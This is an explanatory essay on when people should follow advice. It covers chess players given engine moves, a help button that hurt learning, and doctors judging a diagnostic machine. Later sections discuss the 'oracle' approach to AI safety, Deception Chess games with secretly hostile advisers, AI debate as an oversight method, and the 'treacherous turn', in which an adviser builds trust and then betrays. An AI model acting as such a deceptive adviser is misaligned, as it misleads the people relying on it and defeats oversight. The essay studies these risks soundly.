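Foucart suggests in Lancaster University's *Why don’t we listen to experts?* that the best players may have become good because they listen to advice. The data barely support this. Among players who knew they disagreed with the master, the stronger half adopted the master's answer only three percentage points more often than the weaker half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stronger half also kept their own answer more often.

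### Small stakes and a weak test of the gap

The players had little money at stake. The researchers chose one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid a $10 voucher if it was correct, so each correct answer was worth 25 cents on average. Switching to the master's answer gained a weaker player about 15 cents. Low stakes may have made players careless, but copying the master's answers would have been easiest. Low stakes are a better explanation if players enjoyed relying on their own judgment and gave up little money to do so.

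The paper's main conclusion is that it found no significant evidence that advice narrows the gap between stronger and weaker players, but its test could detect only large effects. The test compared two averages. The first combined weaker players advised by the master with stronger players advised by the casual player, and the second combined stronger players advised by the master with weaker players advised by the casual player. If good advice helps weaker players more, the first average should be higher. It was 40.5%, against 38.4% for the second, and the difference was not statistically significant.

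The test could easily have missed the effect of advice that made the two halves equal. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.1 points. If all players had known which adviser they had, always followed the master and always ignored the casual player, the master's advice would have brought both halves to 75%. The difference between the two averages would then have been only half the initial gap between the halves, (41.8 − 31.2)/2, or 5.3 points.

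Because players got no feedback between rounds, the experiment also provides limited evidence about learning. If the researchers had marked the answers after the first round, a player who gets a third of positions right would have had about a 96% chance of seeing the master do better over ten positions. That might have persuaded many players to follow the master, although most people in the forecasting experiments saw a model beat them and many still bet against it.

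## Chess players given the computer's move during a game

The tournament players in Lebanon only had to evaluate each position before moving on to the next. In a game, a player who accepts a recommended move has to play on from the resulting position, usually without further help, so the best move can be bad advice for that player. Because players have little reason to doubt a chess engine's moves, it is easier to see in chess what happens after people follow correct advice.

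### Revealed moves and warnings

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals and including 36 with official master titles. The players completed full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it alerted them to such moments but didn't recommend a move. In the rest, they had no help.

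A player shown the computer's move at a critical moment also learned that the moment mattered. Comparing revealed moves with warnings that the moment was critical therefore shows what the move itself adds.

Players who saw the best move did best on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, when they had no help. Warnings improved play on the marked move by less, but players also played better on the moves that followed. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that both kinds of help were better than none, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of the revealed moves.

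For expert players, warnings provided over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, while novices gained less from them. A simple model suggests why. Let a be a player's chance of finding the best move without help, and b the chance after a warning. Revealing the move raises the chance to 1, so a warning provides this share of the benefit:

(b − a) / (1 − a).

In an invented example, an expert finds the best move 50% of the time without help and 85% of the time after a warning, so the warning gives 0.35/0.50, or 70%, of the benefit of being told the move. A novice who goes from 20% to 35% gets 0.15/0.80, or 19%. The expert can usually find the move but doesn't know when to spend time looking for it, while the novice often can't find it even after a warning. This calculation covers only the move the warning marks, and counting later moves would favour warnings further.

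### Why play got worse after correct advice

Poulidis and colleagues think that revealed moves reduced players' effort and interrupted their train of thought. Players moved quickly when the tool gave them the answer, and one said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Working out a move includes considering the opponent's likely replies and how to answer them, so a player who copies the move has to start that work a move later. This would explain the slower decisions and extra mistakes, and why warnings, which made players think harder, improved their later moves.

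Another possible explanation is that the engine's move leads to positions that humans find difficult, however carefully they think. In that case, the adviser should recommend a different move, whereas the remedy for lost effort is to make players think before they see the move.

Comparing revealed moves with warnings can't fully separate these explanations. A warned player who finds the engine's move probably understands the resulting position better than a player who was shown the move, while one who misses it reaches a different position, which may be easier to play.

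### The best move for someone who will make mistakes

An engine chooses its move on the assumption that both sides will play superbly afterwards. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, instead rate a move by how well the human is likely to score when playing the rest of the game. They use two quantities:

Q(s, a) = the player's expected score after making move a in position s and then playing on alone.

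V(s) = the player's expected score from position s if the player also chooses the current move.

The benefit of recommending a move is Q(s, a) − V(s). If an adviser can help only once in a game, it should recommend the move with the highest Q in the position where this benefit is largest. But the adviser doesn't know which positions are still to come, so it has to decide whether to help now or wait for a better opportunity.

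Suppose a player can either attack or trade queens, and only this move and the next one matter. After the attack, one good follow-up gives an expected score of 0.90, and anything else gives 0.30. The player finds the good follow-up 40% of the time. After the trade, the right follow-up gives 0.75 and a wrong one 0.60, and the player finds the right one 80% of the time.

An engine prefers the attack, because it would find the right follow-up in both cases and score 0.90 instead of 0.75. For the player, the values are:

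Attack: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.54.

Trade: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.72.

If the player would otherwise choose each move half the time, V is 0.63. Recommending the trade raises the expected score by 0.09, and recommending the attack, which is the engine's move, lowers it by 0.09. The engine's advice is correct by the engine's standard but worse for this player than no advice. The attack is better only for a player who finds the good follow-up more than 70% of the time.

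An engine can also rate two moves equally when one is much better for a human. If the good follow-up to the attack gave 0.75 instead of 0.90, the engine would rate the attack and the trade equally, but the player would score 0.48 with the attack and still 0.72 with the trade.

This weakens one of chess's advantages over football. An engine would instantly give the attack the top grade, but finding out which move suits a human player requires an estimate from the results of many human games, like a win probability in football.

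### Simulated players and real ones

Narayanan and colleagues obtained such estimates by training a neural network on 256 million positions from the online chess site Lichess. Given a position and the players' rating, the network predicts which move a human would make and how the game is likely to end. The researchers then took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings between 800 and 2,400. In each position they compared three moves: the one the human played, the one preferred by the leading engine Stockfish, and the one with the highest predicted value for a human of that rating. The network then played out the rest of each game 64 times, imitating players of that rating on both sides.

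The moves chosen for their value to a human did best at every rating. Their advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than two percentage points at a rating of 800 but about 0.3 points at 2,400, because stronger players make fewer mistakes afterwards. The simulation may exaggerate the advantage, since the same network chose these moves and played out the games.

Testing these differences with real players would take many games. The formula used earlier for fourth-down advice gives about 6,270 games in each group to detect an advantage of 2.5 percentage points, and more than 430,000 to detect an advantage of 0.3 points.

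Narayanan and colleagues therefore tested only positions where the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and a typical human move. About 100 games in each group are enough to detect a difference that large. They recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, and each played 30 fast games against the network. A third of the games began after a typical human move, a third after Stockfish's move, and a third after the move with the highest predicted value for a human. Players could not refuse the move, so the experiment measures how useful the advice is, not whether people accept it.

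Players rated below 2,000 scored significantly better after the moves chosen for humans than after either alternative. In the lowest group, rated 800 to 1,600, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2,000 did about equally well with both kinds of advice, although the network had predicted the same large advantage for them.

Lost effort can't explain the difference among the weaker players, because they had not worked out the opening move in any of the three conditions. The engine's moves must have led to positions they found harder to play. This supports the second explanation for the decline that Poulidis and colleagues observed, but only for weaker players and in positions selected to show the effect. The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary positions.

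The result for strong players is less certain. The seven players in that group played only about 70 games per condition, so a ten-point advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Choosing the positions with the largest predicted advantages also tends to select those where the prediction is most wrong, and Narayanan and colleagues note that strong players are especially hard to model. However, the network seems to have overestimated how well the weakest players would cope with Stockfish's moves.

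### How long the help lasts

The case against the engine's move depends on the player having to continue alone. In the queen-trade example, suppose there is a chance r that the adviser will also reveal the next move. The values become:

Attack: 0.54 + 0.36r.

Trade: 0.72 + 0.03r.

The attack is better once r exceeds about 55%. An adviser that will probably help again can recommend a difficult move, because the player won't have to find the follow-up.

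Narayanan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated whole games with repeated help. For players rated 800, the moves chosen for humans did better than Stockfish's even when the adviser chose half of the player's moves. For players rated 2,400, the moves chosen for humans did better only when the adviser chose up to 5% of the player's moves, or about two in a forty-move game, and Stockfish's did better when help was more frequent.

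In *freestyle chess*, players can consult an engine on every move, so they can't justify overruling it on the grounds that the resulting position would be too hard for them to play. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, overconfident grandmasters overruled their engines too often in these tournaments, while the best freestyle players did so only a handful of times a game. Many of the grandmasters' decisions to overrule the engine were therefore probably underreliance.

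A human–engine team can succeed even if the human's overrides don't help, so testing whether a freestyle player adds anything requires comparing the team with the engine playing alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person does better with AI than without it, from *synergy*, where the team also does better than the AI alone. The experiments with revealed moves and warnings show augmentation, but an engine playing alone would have beaten all the participants.

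Opening preparation is closer to the case where help suddenly stops. Tournament players study openings with an engine and memorise its moves, but have to think for themselves once the opponent plays a move they haven't prepared for. A player who has learned a sharp line without understanding it may then be left with an attack they can't follow up.

Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared human and computer games using a network-based measure and found that engines keep positions tense for longer. Humans may simplify positions to allow for their own limits and keep playing accurately. Some moves that an engine marks as slightly inferior may therefore be sensible for the people who make them.

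### Seeing what comes after the move

A player who learns how to follow up a difficult move has less reason to refuse it. Evidence from the board game Go suggests that experts gain more from seeing an AI's reasoning than its moves alone. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals did not change their strategy after watching the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player. Their decisions improved only after open-source programs let them examine the reasoning behind such moves.

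The open-source programs came later, and professionals might have improved at that time for other reasons, so the researchers compared players who had access to the programs with players who did not, including some doing military service. The comparison supports the view that access mattered. However, besides getting explanations, players could try out any move and see its consequences, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

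*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. The grandmasters spent two hours on a first set of positions, one hour studying AlphaZero's choices and two hours on a final set. While studying, they saw the sequence of moves that the program searched most, along with its second and third choices. This showed them how AlphaZero would continue, which a single recommended move doesn't show.

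The researchers asked the grandmasters to give either the move they would play or a ranked list of candidate moves, and to write down their thoughts. These responses can show whether a player never considered the program's move or considered it and preferred another. Revealing the move may be enough for a player who missed it, but one who rejected it needs a reason to think it is better, or help with the moves that follow.

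### Twelve weeks with a help button

Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani also studied how the freedom to ask for the best move affects learning. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they recruited 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. The players trained at home for 12 weeks and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

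In Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all players faced an engine set to their own level and were alerted when they had an important opportunity. After they moved, the platform either confirmed that the move was best or showed and explained the best move. At these moments, one randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move before playing, without first trying to find it.

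Players without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who had it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the difference remained in tests several weeks after training ended.

In the training games, however, players with the button did better at first, and the others caught up only gradually. Anyone who judged the button by these results would have had good reason to keep using it.

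But many players understood that using the button was hurting their learning. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later ..." Even so, average requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. When the researchers asked players with the button what kind of training they would like in future, the most common answer, given by 40%, was training with no tips. A lack of feedback can't fully explain overreliance among people who knew they were overusing the button.

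Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%. Less practice would then explain a little under half of the difference between the groups, and learning less in each game would explain the rest.

The harm came mainly from asking for help with problems that were challenging but solvable for the player. Asking about trivial or far too difficult problems made little difference. This finding is less certain than the difference between the groups, because players chose when to ask for help, and those who asked about solvable problems may have been less persistent in other ways too.

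Having the button reduced learning at least as much for stronger players as for beginners. The reduction was smaller for more motivated players, but they still learned less with the button than without it. Players with and without the button both improved more than club members who did not use the platform, so the training seems to have helped even those who had the button, although members who took part may have been keener to begin with.

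Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests. Either might preserve some of the effort that helps people learn. But the experiment only compared having unlimited access to the button with having no button, so it doesn't show how long the delay or how strict the limit would need to be.

### Which refusals make sense

A player who must continue without the engine can reasonably refuse its best move if they would probably mishandle the resulting position. The move they play instead must also be easier to follow up, not just more familiar or their own idea. In the positions that Narayanan and colleagues selected, typical human moves did worse than moves chosen to suit human players, so players can't assume that their own preferences already allow for their weaknesses.

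The players in Lebanon could not justify their refusals in this way, because they never had to play on from the positions they evaluated.

Players may also misjudge what is too difficult for them. Overconfidence can lead them to accept an engine's move that they can't follow up, as well as to reject good advice. The player in the queen-trade example should attack only if they can find the follow-up more than 70% of the time. If they believe they will find it 80% of the time but the true figure is 40%, they will follow the engine and lower their expected score from 0.72 to 0.54. The lowest-rated players overestimate themselves most, so they may be especially likely to make this mistake.

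A player can rely too much on the computer even when its move suits them, if they stop thinking. In a single game, the revealed moves helped overall despite the mistakes that followed, so refusing them all would have been worse. It may be better to accept the move and use the time saved to work out what comes next, though Poulidis and colleagues did not test this separately.

The aim of training is to play better later without help, so a player should try to find a move before looking at the engine's. The players who improved most saw the best moves they had missed only after choosing their own.

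## Chess players whose advisers may be lying

A player who sees a chess engine's best move may doubt whether it suits them, but has no reason to suspect that the move was chosen to make them lose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment that gives players a reason to suspect this. A player gets advice from a program far stronger than the player or the opponent. A random draw decides whether the program is one trained to help the player win or one trained to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the result.

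In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by sending and receiving messages. Some researchers have suggested confining a very capable system to this role until they have verified its aims. Miller and colleagues wanted to find out whether a weaker party can safely get anything useful from such a system. They described how to train both kinds of adviser, first with another program as the player and later with humans, but left building them to others.

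### Why honest advisers struggle to be believed

The strongest move in a position can look odd or even weak to a human, so an honest adviser may have to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong. A hostile adviser can copy anything an honest one says to prove its good intentions. But recommending obviously bad moves would expose it, and the good moves it offers to win trust may give the player a position they can win without further help.

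One good-looking move should barely change the player's mind about whether an adviser is honest. Suppose one adviser in three is honest, and an honest adviser's moves look good to the player 90% of the time and strange otherwise. A hostile adviser gives mostly sound advice to stay credible, so its moves look good 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one good-looking move raises the probability that the adviser is honest from 33% to only 36%.

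After a good-looking move: 0.5 × 0.90/0.80 ≈ 0.56, or a 36% chance that the adviser is honest.

After a strange-looking move: 0.5 × 0.10/0.20 = 0.25, or a 20% chance.

A good-looking move raises trust by three percentage points, and a strange one lowers it by 13. An honest adviser needs about six good-looking moves to make up for one strange one. A hostile adviser can't simply avoid strange moves, though, because if players knew that it did, a strange move would prove an adviser honest.

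How much trust a player needs before following advice depends on how well they would do alone. Let A be the player's expected score without advice, F the score from always following an honest adviser, and H the score from always following a hostile one. A player who can't judge the advice at all should still follow it if the chance q that the adviser is honest satisfies

q > (A − H) / (F − H).

In an even game, with A = 0.5, F = 0.95 and H = 0.05, the player should follow the advice only if the adviser is more likely to be honest than hostile. In a nearly lost position, with A = 0.1, a 6% chance of honesty is enough. Miller and colleagues use the example of a prize behind one of N doors. A guess succeeds with probability 1/N, so the player should open the door the adviser names whenever q, the chance that the adviser is honest, is above 1/N. With ten doors, the player should follow the advice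 even if 85% of advisers are hostile.

Miller and colleagues wanted to set the odds so that always ignoring the adviser would beat always obeying it, because blind obedience doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Players would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch. The researchers would look for the chance of honesty below which players stop listening altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%, because players would have to ignore more advisers.

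### When good advice reveals good aims

Sometimes one piece of good advice is enough to show that an adviser is honest. In another of their examples, the player must open two doors in turn, and the adviser names a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. An honest adviser names the door with the great prize first. A hostile adviser would never do that, because the trust it gained would only let it keep the player from the small prize. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion. Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*, because the two kinds of adviser behave differently and so reveal which they are.

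Now suppose there is also a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, but only if the player opens its door second. A hostile adviser would give away the great prize to lead the player into the trap, so it would copy whatever an honest adviser did to earn trust. For example, the great prize might be worth 10, the small prize 1 and the trap −100. If both kinds of adviser name the great prize first, the player learns nothing about the adviser from finding it. With 100 doors left, opening one at random loses 0.99 on average, while following the adviser is worth q − 100(1 − q). The player should follow the adviser only if q is above 98%.

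### Two games of Deception Chess

In October 2023, members of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is often discussed, began organising chess games in which human advisers stood in for AIs. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wondered whether people could rely on untrusted AI systems to help make AI safe. Three stronger players advised a weak player against a computer, and two of them secretly wanted the weak player to lose. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was both the organiser and the honest adviser. The ratings for that game are rough estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale.

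| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | 1,500–1,600 | About 1,900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | 1,200–1,300 | Officially 1,400 on Chess.com, probably weaker |
| Time allowed | 3 hours, about 2.5 used | 3 hours, just over 2 used |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's final view of the advisers | 70% sure that a liar was honest | Named both liars |

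In the first game, the player's first big mistake was a pawn advance on move 17, which a hostile adviser suggested. Zane overlooked the computer's reply and hardly objected, but the player noted who had recommended the move. On move 21, Zane favoured an aggressive queen move. The other hostile adviser warned that the queen could get trapped and accused Zane of plotting, so the player chose a quieter move. That adviser had made up the danger, but an engine later showed that it was real. The lie had saved the player from a possibly losing mistake and made the liar more credible. On move 30, Zane proposed a pawn push to reach a simple winning endgame, but it looked like a sacrifice and nobody trusted it.

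The player won anyway. One liar had confessed by then, and the player thought the other liar was more likely than Zane to be honest. That liar had planned to build trust with good advice and betray the player later, but the computer played so badly that the game was decided before the betrayal. Miller and colleagues had foreseen that hostile advisers would run this risk.

In the second game, the honest adviser strongly recommended trading queens on move 17, but the player followed the other two. On move 22, a hostile adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player was running out of time and captured at once. He lost his queen and soon the game. Afterwards, he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when he learned that there were two, he named the other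 with 90% confidence.

The winner trusted the wrong adviser and the loser identified both liars, so neither result reflected how well the player had judged the advisers' aims. Winning the first game was also less impressive than it seems. By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 should score about 9% against an opponent rated 1,250, while an adviser rated 1,550 should score about 85%. A player who picked an adviser at random and always obeyed would score about a third of 85%, or 28%, even if following hostile advice always lost the game. The player could gain a lot from advice without telling honest advisers from hostile ones.

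### What the participants criticised

Zane organised only two games, far too few to estimate how often hostile advisers succeed. Participants also thought the advisers in the first game were too close to the player in strength. The player found it easier to compare recommended moves than to come up with good ones, but doubted that this would hold with a larger gap. In the second game, where the gap was larger, the advisers could hardly discuss positions more than a move or two ahead. They had to argue from general principles instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions.

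The second player also misunderstood chess notation and made at least one move he hadn't intended. One reader argued that such confusion belongs in the test, because people who depend on AI advice will often be confused too. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading notation would lose even with three honest advisers. A third reader had proposed control games with only honest advisers, which would show how much of the loss was due to deception.

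Other proposals included giving a single adviser a secret goal over ten games, and using a weaker computer opponent so that a loss would be stronger evidence of successful deception. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane planned to use separate positions with anonymous advice. Each position would have one clearly best move that the advisers could nearly always find and the player could not. Zane preferred positions that call for long-term judgment, because players can often check a short forced sequence themselves. Anonymity would stop players from judging advisers by how their earlier suggestions had turned out.

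In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tested single positions in which one person wrote the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive "AI". In one position, a reader with a chess rating of about 1,450 agreed with the honest side at first. But that side's analysis soon ran more than three moves deep, and the reader, unable to check it, grew suspicious and switched to the deceptive side. The two sides' moves were close in strength, so this mistake would have done little harm. In the other position, a reader questioned both sides about many continuations but never asked about the capture that refuted the deceptive side's move. The reader trusted that side with 75% confidence, and its move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size.

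Another reader picked the better move in the first position partly because it looked less natural, guessing with about 60% confidence that a computer had found it and a human had thought of the other. This worked against a human deceiver, but a program able to predict this reasoning could exploit it.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

Researchers have tested similar situations outside chess. In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and a less capable judge questions it and decides. In *debate*, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. Supporters of debate hope that lies are harder to keep up than to expose. Miller and colleagues suggested a similar debate for chess, in which an honest program and a hostile one argue in front of the player.

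In early experiments, debate helped when the advisers could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found in 2024 that debate without such hidden information did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two larger studies have since tested people as judges.

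Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false. Half of them held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were skeptical. The study ran 448 sessions with debate and 448 with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

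Having a single adviser didn't help, and the sessions in which the adviser disagreed with the judge show why. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves 75% of the time, but judges who started out right gave up the right answer 51% of the time. Because judges were usually right at the start, the adviser was wrong in 63% of these disagreements, and judges spoiled more answers (71) than they corrected (62).

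These judges switched in 60% of the sessions in which the adviser disagreed. The chess players in Lebanon adopted an identified master's answer in only about 40% of disagreements, even though the master was far more reliable. The master gave no reasons, whereas the AI adviser argued for three rounds and cited sources. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but a good argument may sway people more than an adviser's known strength.

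A second adviser gave judges some protection. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden information, on little-known scientific and technical topics. Their experiments involved 507 people, who each judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The improvement within the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly eight points. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started lower.

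Combining several judges' answers after a debate raised accuracy further, to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the case afterwards added nothing. Individual confidence was also informative, since answers with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

The newer studies make a better case for debate with human judges than existed in 2024, but the results for AI judges remain mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance might explain that drop. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic tasks only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single independent critique gave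 most of the benefit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did better when advisers worked through their disagreements step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

Debate also guarantees that one of the two advisers defends the right answer, an advantage people often lack. The player in Deception Chess could count on one of the three advisers being honest, and sensibly treated unanimous advice as a strong signal. Agreement among several AI advisers would be much weaker evidence if they might all be hostile or share the same error.

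### What a good record shows about an adviser's aims

A record of good results shows that an adviser can give good advice. How much it shows about the adviser's aims depends on what a hostile adviser would have done in the same cases. Suppose a player thinks an adviser is equally likely to be honest or hostile, and that a hostile one would do visible harm in a random 1% of cases. After 100 good results, the odds of honesty are 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance. Reaching 95% takes almost 300 good results. If a hostile adviser would instead give good advice until one decisive occasion, good results before then are no evidence of honesty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this switch from helping to harming a *treacherous turn*, and Miller and colleagues hoped that chess might offer a harmless way to observe it.

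*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) shows how easily people can miss a switch from good advice to bad. A chatbot gave participants good cybersecurity advice on three tasks and then, without their knowledge, bad advice on two more. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Everyone received the good advice first, so the study can't show whether the chatbot's good record led them to follow the bad advice.

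Noise makes a hostile adviser even harder to detect. In football, it would take thousands of games to detect a small harm from bad advice, as many as to detect an equal benefit from good advice. A bad result also doesn't prove that the adviser had bad intentions. Zane was honest but recommended the queen move that could have lost the first game.

Good results are stronger evidence of good aims when a hostile adviser would have had to give up something valuable to produce them, as with the great prize in the game without a trap. One good result when much is at stake can therefore be stronger evidence than hundreds on trivial matters, provided the adviser has no better opportunity for harm later. Someone who consults an AI system for years can rarely be sure that no such opportunity will come.

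People can sometimes check a claim without trusting whoever makes it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such checks are enough, using the example of an organiser who tests randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If a bad schedule violates at least a tenth of its requirements, 29 random checks, each judged correctly, leave less than a 5% chance of accepting it, however persuasive the adviser is. But if the organiser mistakes one satisfied requirement in 100 for a violation and rejects the schedule at the first failure, 29 checks would reject a perfect schedule about a quarter of the time. A coach or chess player who gets a single recommendation can't use this method, because there is no list of requirements to sample from.

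## Supervisors who can override the machine

Unlike a coach or chess player with a single recommendation, a doctor who uses the same diagnostic program for years can compare its advice with the outcomes of thousands of patients. If she isn't biased against machines, she should eventually learn whether the program judges better than she does, and use it accordingly. In one theoretical model, she may not learn this because she never sees some of the outcomes she needs. In another, she knows the program is better but overrides it to look competent.

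### Learning only from the patients who have a biopsy

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a supervisor who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision with a machine's recommendation. In the main example, a doctor forms her own impression of each patient, sees the machine's recommendation and decides whether to order a biopsy. Only a biopsy shows her whether the patient has the disease, and therefore whether the machine was right.

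Let b be her belief that the machine is the better judge, expressed as a probability. Whenever a biopsy reveals the truth, she applies Bayes' rule to the odds, b/(1 − b):

new odds = old odds × (chance that a better machine would give this recommendation) / (chance that a worse machine would give it).

Both chances are for a patient with the condition the biopsy revealed.

Suppose one patient in ten has the disease and the doctor judges 80% of patients correctly, whether they are sick or healthy. A better machine would judge 90% correctly and a worse one 70%. She orders a biopsy if she puts a patient's risk above 10%. She should then follow the machine when b, her probability that it is the better one, is above 50%, and her own impression when b is below 50%. Each correct recommendation she can check multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each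 error multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third.

The table follows seven patients. The machine really is better, and the doctor starts out 60% sure of it.

| Patient | Machine recommends a biopsy | Doctor's own impression favours one | What happens | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Biopsy finds disease | 66% |
| 2 | No | Yes | No biopsy | 66% |
| 3 | Yes | No | Biopsy finds nothing | 39% |
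| 4 | Yes | No | No biopsy | 39% |
| 5 | No | Yes | Biopsy finds nothing | 45% |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Biopsy finds disease | 52% |
| 7 | Yes | No | Biopsy finds nothing | 26% |

The doctor's judgment differs from the machine's on patients 2 and 4, so these cases could have shown her whose judgment is better. She follows the machine on patient 2 and overrides it on patient 4, but neither patient has a biopsy, so she learns nothing from either case. After seven patients, she trusts the machine much less than she did at the start, even though its judgments are better than hers.

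### Why her belief may never settle

To find the source of the problem, de Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with two others who follow simpler rules. One always follows her own impression and only notes what the machine recommends. In the long run, she is certain to learn how accurate the machine is. She biopsies only patients she suspects are ill, but the machine does not influence which patients those are, so she can check it both when it recommends a biopsy and when it recommends against one. A better machine will be right for 90% of these patients and a worse one for 70%.

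The other doctor always obeys the machine, and she can still misjudge how good it is. Of every 100 patients, the better machine recommends a biopsy for nine of the ten who are sick and nine of the 90 who are healthy. It is right about 90 patients, but she never learns that it was right about the 81 healthy patients it spared. She sees only the biopsy results, and half of the biopsies find nothing. One success and one error together multiply the odds that the machine is better than she is by 1.29/3, or 0.43, so she soon concludes that it is worse.

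A doctor who is free to override the machine moves back and forth between these two rules. While she distrusts the machine, she relies on her own judgment, so her biopsies test it fairly and her trust recovers. Once her belief in the machine passes 50%, she follows it, but then half of the biopsies it recommends find nothing and her trust falls again. With these accuracies, she will waver forever if fewer than about 33% of patients have the disease. The machine would do better alone, although an observer might think the two work well together.

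When acting is usually the right choice, the danger is trusting a bad machine. Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of applicants correctly and has a machine that judges only 70% correctly. Of every 100 applicants, 80 would repay, and she lends when she thinks the chance of repayment is above 80%. If she follows the machine, she lends to 56 people who repay and six who don't. On her own, she would have lent to 64 who repay and four who don't. But she sees 90% of the machine's loans repaid, so she trusts it more, and she never learns that it rejected 24 applicants who would have repaid.

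If this loan officer starts out relying on her own judgment, she will see the machine reject many people who then repay, and she may dismiss it for good. So early luck can determine whether she ends up right or wrong about the machine. With these accuracies, she can end up permanently trusting the worse machine whenever more than about 65% of applicants would repay.

### How rational these supervisors are

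The doctor uses Bayes' rule correctly on the patients who have a biopsy but ignores the evidence from the rest. The better machine recommends a biopsy for 18 patients in 100, while a worse one would recommend it for 34, so she could tell them apart by counting recommendations. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor who fully uses this evidence always learns the truth. By their formula, the doctor would learn it even if she gave patients without a biopsy only about 43% of the correct weight.

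She can use that evidence, however, only if she knows how common the disease is and how accurate a better and a worse machine would be. The model assumes she knows this, but few real supervisors do when a system is new. It also assumes the machine never changes, although developers often update their machines. Finally, it assumes the doctor always does what seems best for the current patient, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. That is plausible when the test is invasive, but less so when checking is easy.

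De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider supervisors who overreact to a machine's errors. If the doctor counted each error as three, she would end up certain that the better machine was worse. The same overreaction would keep the loan officer from trusting the worse machine. Whether overreacting helps or harms therefore depends on how often action is the right choice in the job.

The selective-feedback model predicts that people will trust a machine too little where action is rarely right and sometimes too much where it is usually right, whereas simple dislike of machines would lead them to underuse both good and bad ones. The model also predicts that people will change their minds repeatedly, and that showing them the results of rejected options will solve the problem. According to ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, frequent overrides are therefore not necessarily a sign of mistrust.

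### Punts, chess moves and taxi drivers

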